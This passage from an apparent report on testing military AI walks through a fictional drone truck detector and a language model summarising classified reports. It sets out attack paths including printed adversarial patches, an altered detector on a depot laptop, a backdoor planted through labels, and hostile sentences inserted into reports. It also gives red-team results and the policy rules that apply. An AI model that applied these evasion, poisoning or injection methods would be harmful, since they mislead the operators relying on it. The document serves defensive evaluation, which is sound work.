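| Risk statement | All test results and their conditions | Test team | A short statement of risk and uncertainty | Another team could repeat the tests from the record |
| Decision | Risk statement, the units' need for the drone | Authorising official, advised by the commander | Acceptance, restriction or withdrawal, with an expiry date | The official has signed and named who carries out each condition |
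| Retesting | The decision, planned updates | Programme office | A list of events and the tests each one triggers | Every event has a person whose job is to notice it |

The commander names two losses. A convoy might drive into an ambush because the drone showed an empty road, or artillery might fire on a civilian truck because the detector marked it as military. The rest of this example covers the ambush.

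As before, crews miss 15% of trucks on plain video and 5% with the detector. The commander decides that under every attack in the test, crews with the detector must miss no more trucks than crews watching plain video. A fixed limit of, say, 15% would be less suitable because a good camouflage net might push any crew past it through no fault of the detector.

The programme office starts its inventory from the earlier table of ten components and writes to every supplier. An engineer fills one gap by using the build server to list the indirect libraries. Two gaps remain, because the subcontractor never recorded who labelled which image and the base model's developer will not describe its training data. The team assumes that the enemy could have influenced both the labels and the training data until someone shows otherwise. This may be too pessimistic, but it stops readers from assuming that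 components of unknown origin are safe.

To rank the attack paths, the testers can follow the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February. Its procedure combines the attack surface with the functions that matter most to the mission, intelligence about the enemy, the system's design and its known vulnerabilities. The drone's testers produce this list:

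| Attack path | What the enemy needs | Effect if it works | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net over a truck | Ordinary equipment | Hides one truck from software and people | Field |
| Patch designed on the public base model | A download and a printer | Hides each truck that carries a patch | Laboratory, then field |
| Patch designed on a captured detector | An intact crashed drone | The same, probably more reliably | Laboratory |
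| Altered detector on the depot laptop | A recruited technician or an infected memory stick | Changes every drone that the depot updates | Laboratory |
| Backdoor planted through labels | A recruited labeller, months in advance | Hides marked trucks from the whole fleet | Laboratory |

The testers rank the attack paths by how easily an attacker could gain access, and break ties by how severe the effect would be. They do not multiply separate scores for access and effect, because the product would look precise without measuring anything. The labelling path ranks last, but they keep it on the list because its effect would be the worst and a basic check takes little effort.

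Before attacking anything, the testers search the drone and the build server for signs of an earlier intrusion, so they do not mistake someone else's malicious code for the effect of their own tests. Then an engineer loads an altered detector onto the depot laptop, and the drone accepts it. The manufacturer adds a digital signature check and a list of trusted versions. The engineer tries again with an altered detector and an outdated one, and the drone rejects both.

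To check the labels, independent workers relabel a random sample of 3,000 of the 100,000 training images. If a dishonest labeller had left the boxes off 250 trucks with a white stripe, the sample would contain seven or eight of them on average, and the team would probably notice the stripe when it compared the errors. If the labeller had doctored only 20 images, the sample would have about a 54% chance of containing none. The team finds no pattern, so it can largely rule out clumsy, large-scale poisoning, but not a backdoor that needs only a few images.

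The patch designed on the public base model works in digital tests, so the team takes it to the field test. A patch designed on the drone's own detector works even better in digital tests, but the team has no range time left to fly the drone against it and records whether it would work in the field as an open question.

A red team from outside the programme then runs 160 flights over eight days, each with one truck as the target. Crews do not know where the truck is or what is on it. Afterwards, other crews watch recordings of the flights without the detector's boxes. The red team also tests a plain sheet the same size as the patch, a comparison that some of the laboratory studies left out.

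| Condition | Flights | Trucks missed with the detector | Trucks missed on plain video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered truck | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain sheet on the roof | 40 | 3 | 6 |
| Camouflage net | 40 | 14 | 15 |
| Computed patch | 40 | 18 | 5 |

The net and the patch look like similar problems when crews use the detector, but the plain-video column shows how they differ. The net hides the truck from all crews, so switching off the detector would not help. The patch works only because crews trust the detector when it draws no box, and crews watching plain video notice the bright sheet. The drone therefore exceeds the commander's limit for the patch but not for the net.

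The risk statement has to give the test conditions with the results. It would say that an enemy with a printer and the public base model can hide trucks from crews who rely on the detector. In tests in daylight on dry roads, with one type of truck and one patch design, crews missed 18 of 40 patched trucks, so the true miss rate in those conditions is probably between 29% and 62%. The team found no backdoor but cannot exclude one. Intelligence staff add a separate judgement of how likely the enemy is to use patches, with their reasons. A single score like SABER's would hide most of these distinctions.

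The official can now compare the options. Crews with the detector miss 5% of ordinary trucks and about 45% of patched ones, while crews on plain video miss 15% and about 13%. Crews therefore miss fewer trucks overall with the detector as long as the enemy has patched less than about 24% of them, although the uncertainty in the patch result means that this threshold could be anywhere from 17% to 38%.

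Withdrawing the detector would therefore give up a benefit because of an attack that the enemy may never use. The official restricts its use instead. On convoy routes, one person watches the detector's boxes and another watches the plain video, and they report a truck if either sees it. They would miss a patched truck only if both missed it, which could have happened on at most five of the 40 patch flights. This requires an extra person for every drone. The approval expires after six months, or earlier if the manufacturer releases a new detector.

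The Department of War lists changes that call for a reassessment, including software releases, new components, new attack techniques and changes in the mission. The office turns these into observable events. A new detector triggers the laboratory tests and another 40 flights against the patch. If a drone comes down intact in enemy territory, the red team flies against the patch it left untested, because the enemy may now be able to design a similar one. If researchers find a backdoor in the public base model, engineers check whether the drone's detector has inherited it. A move to a snowy region requires new trials without an enemy as well. The list works only if the unit that loses a drone knows it must tell the office.

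### A language model on a classified network

Suppose analysts on a secret network use a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports. The same eight steps apply, but assessors would work mostly with text rather than the physical world.

The commander might count a summary as a loss if it leaves out a warning or gives an analyst facts they have no need to know. A tester can check a detector's answer by looking at the road, but judging a summary requires a written list of the facts it must contain.

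The inventory has fewer physical parts but more gaps, because only the supplier knows how the model was trained and only the government can see how analysts use it. The team also has to list the standing instructions, document stores, tools, permissions and saved notes, any of which an administrator can change in minutes without changing the model.

On an isolated network, text inside approved reports moves to the top of the ranking, and internet attacks move down. A poisoned update from the supplier needs much more access but could affect every user.

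Tests that require full access may not be possible. Government engineers with a copy of the weights can scan them for backdoors, but they cannot inspect training data that the supplier keeps. If the model is rented, they may have neither the weights nor the data. The team should list the attack paths it could not test and should not treat a good score on ordinary questions as a substitute for the missing tests.

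The red team should work on a separate copy of the network, because a planted sentence on the real one could mislead someone making a real decision. The team adds hostile sentences to some reports and counts how many of the required facts still appear in the summaries. It repeats each test because the model may answer differently each time. If an important warning is missing in 3 of 300 runs, the estimated failure rate is about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 3%. Analysts then use the summaries in a realistic exercise, and the team checks whether they notice the missing facts.

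The official has more ways to restrict a language model than to restrict a detector. The official could let the model read reports but not send messages, and could limit it to documents that the analyst using it is allowed to see. The official could also require the model to link each statement to its source, which helps the analyst catch invented facts but not omitted ones. Any new model, tool, document source or set of standing instructions would trigger a retest.

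### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the drone example, testers measured the misses and an official decided what to do about them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues for a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. It takes the idea from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide, through its institutions, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people.

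Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has settled such limits for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead. These groups justify looser limits by pointing to an arms race with China. Khlaaf and Myers West say the groups have also changed the meaning of established terms. Engineers traditionally write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit someone has already set for a particular use. Some AI companies use the same term for documents that set their own targets or make broad claims about what a model will not do. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will take such terms as proof that a system meets the traditional standard.

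It makes a similar objection to general tests of a model's abilities. An aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not aircraft in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is little evidence of whether it can safely help choose targets. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, Task Force Lima, nevertheless took the general approach.

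Engineering safety integrity levels, by contrast, limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure on 1% to 10% of those occasions, and the highest on 0.001% to 0.01%. If the army treated the drone's detector as a protective function, its usual 5% miss rate would meet the lowest level, but its 45% miss rate against the patch would not meet any.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection applies directly to the commander's limit in the drone example, which compares the detector with crews watching plain video. The fictional results partly support them, since the detector beats people until the enemy uses a patch, and then does far worse. Comparing both under the same attack addresses that problem for the attacks tested, but not for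 attacks nobody thought of.

Supporters of faster adoption, including Hegseth in his AI strategy, reply that delay is the greater danger. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower case for adjusting the Pentagon's test safety rules (CNAS, 2025). It argues that the failure of a large uncrewed system may still be expensive and disrupt operations, but that the risk to human life differs from when a crewed system fails. This is a good argument for letting testers crash more drones on a range, but it does not help much with the convoy, because the convoy's drivers are on the road whether or not the drone has a pilot.

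The claim that only AI technologists seek to set the limits is overstated for the Pentagon, where officials sign the authorizations. But the tailoring guide lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance, so two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same drone without either breaking a rule. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise finds that the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It recommends tests for specific missions, which would partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection.

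Who sets each limit on a detector's errors should depend on who bears the risk. A commander can reasonably decide how many hidden trucks a convoy may risk missing, since the commander also knows the consequences of not sending the convoy. But the people in a civilian truck have no say in the army's decision, so ministers or legislators should limit how often software may mark such a truck as a target, and should do so before a programme has a detector it wants to field.

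### What the rules require

American instructions and manuals on testing set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advisory.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The list of threats does not mention physical evasion attacks, such as printed patches. The word "including" leaves room for them, but an official who worked only from the list could write a compliant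 policy that overlooks them.

The same section required the Pentagon to review its AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection and assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so an outsider might not be able to tell a late report from one that only the committees have read. Section 1513 of the act covers security requirements for AI contractors, and section 1533 covers a common framework for assessing AI models.

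The 2024 manual on operational testing is more specific. Testers must withhold some test data from the developer, so that the developer cannot train the model to pass. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and technical specifications, and decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware. However, the manual does not apply to generative AI, including the models behind GenAI.mil, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

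The 2026 manual on cyber testing covers all Pentagon systems, including prototypes. It requires teams independent of the developers to test a system before every authorization decision. The working group that plans the tests includes AI specialists only "as appropriate", so a programme office could decide that the group doesn't need one for a drone with a trained detector.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to manage ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life. NATO members agreed on six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and their revised 2024 strategy calls for shared testing arrangements. The principles are political commitments, and each ally still decides how to test its own systems.

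| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | An AI security policy, a review and a report to Congress | Which tests to run, what counts as a pass, whether to publish |
| US manual on operational testing of AI, 2024 | Poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction in survivability tests; withheld test data; criteria for retesting | Generative AI, reinforcement learning, pass marks |
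| US manual on cyber testing, 2026 | Independent tests before every authorization decision; reassessment after changes | When AI specialists take part |
| US tailoring guide, 2025 | Nothing beyond existing duties | Risk tolerance, choice of protections |
| JSP 936 | Named senior officers; risk management throughout a system's life | A pass mark for any particular attack |
| NATO principles | A political commitment to responsible use | Methods, limits and enforcement |

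These rules also differ in how easily officials can set them aside. Emil Michael approved the 2026 manual about six weeks after Hegseth's strategy listed testing among the obstacles to remove. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board could exempt the example drone from a test required only by a manual, but it could not cancel the policy and report that Congress ordered by law.
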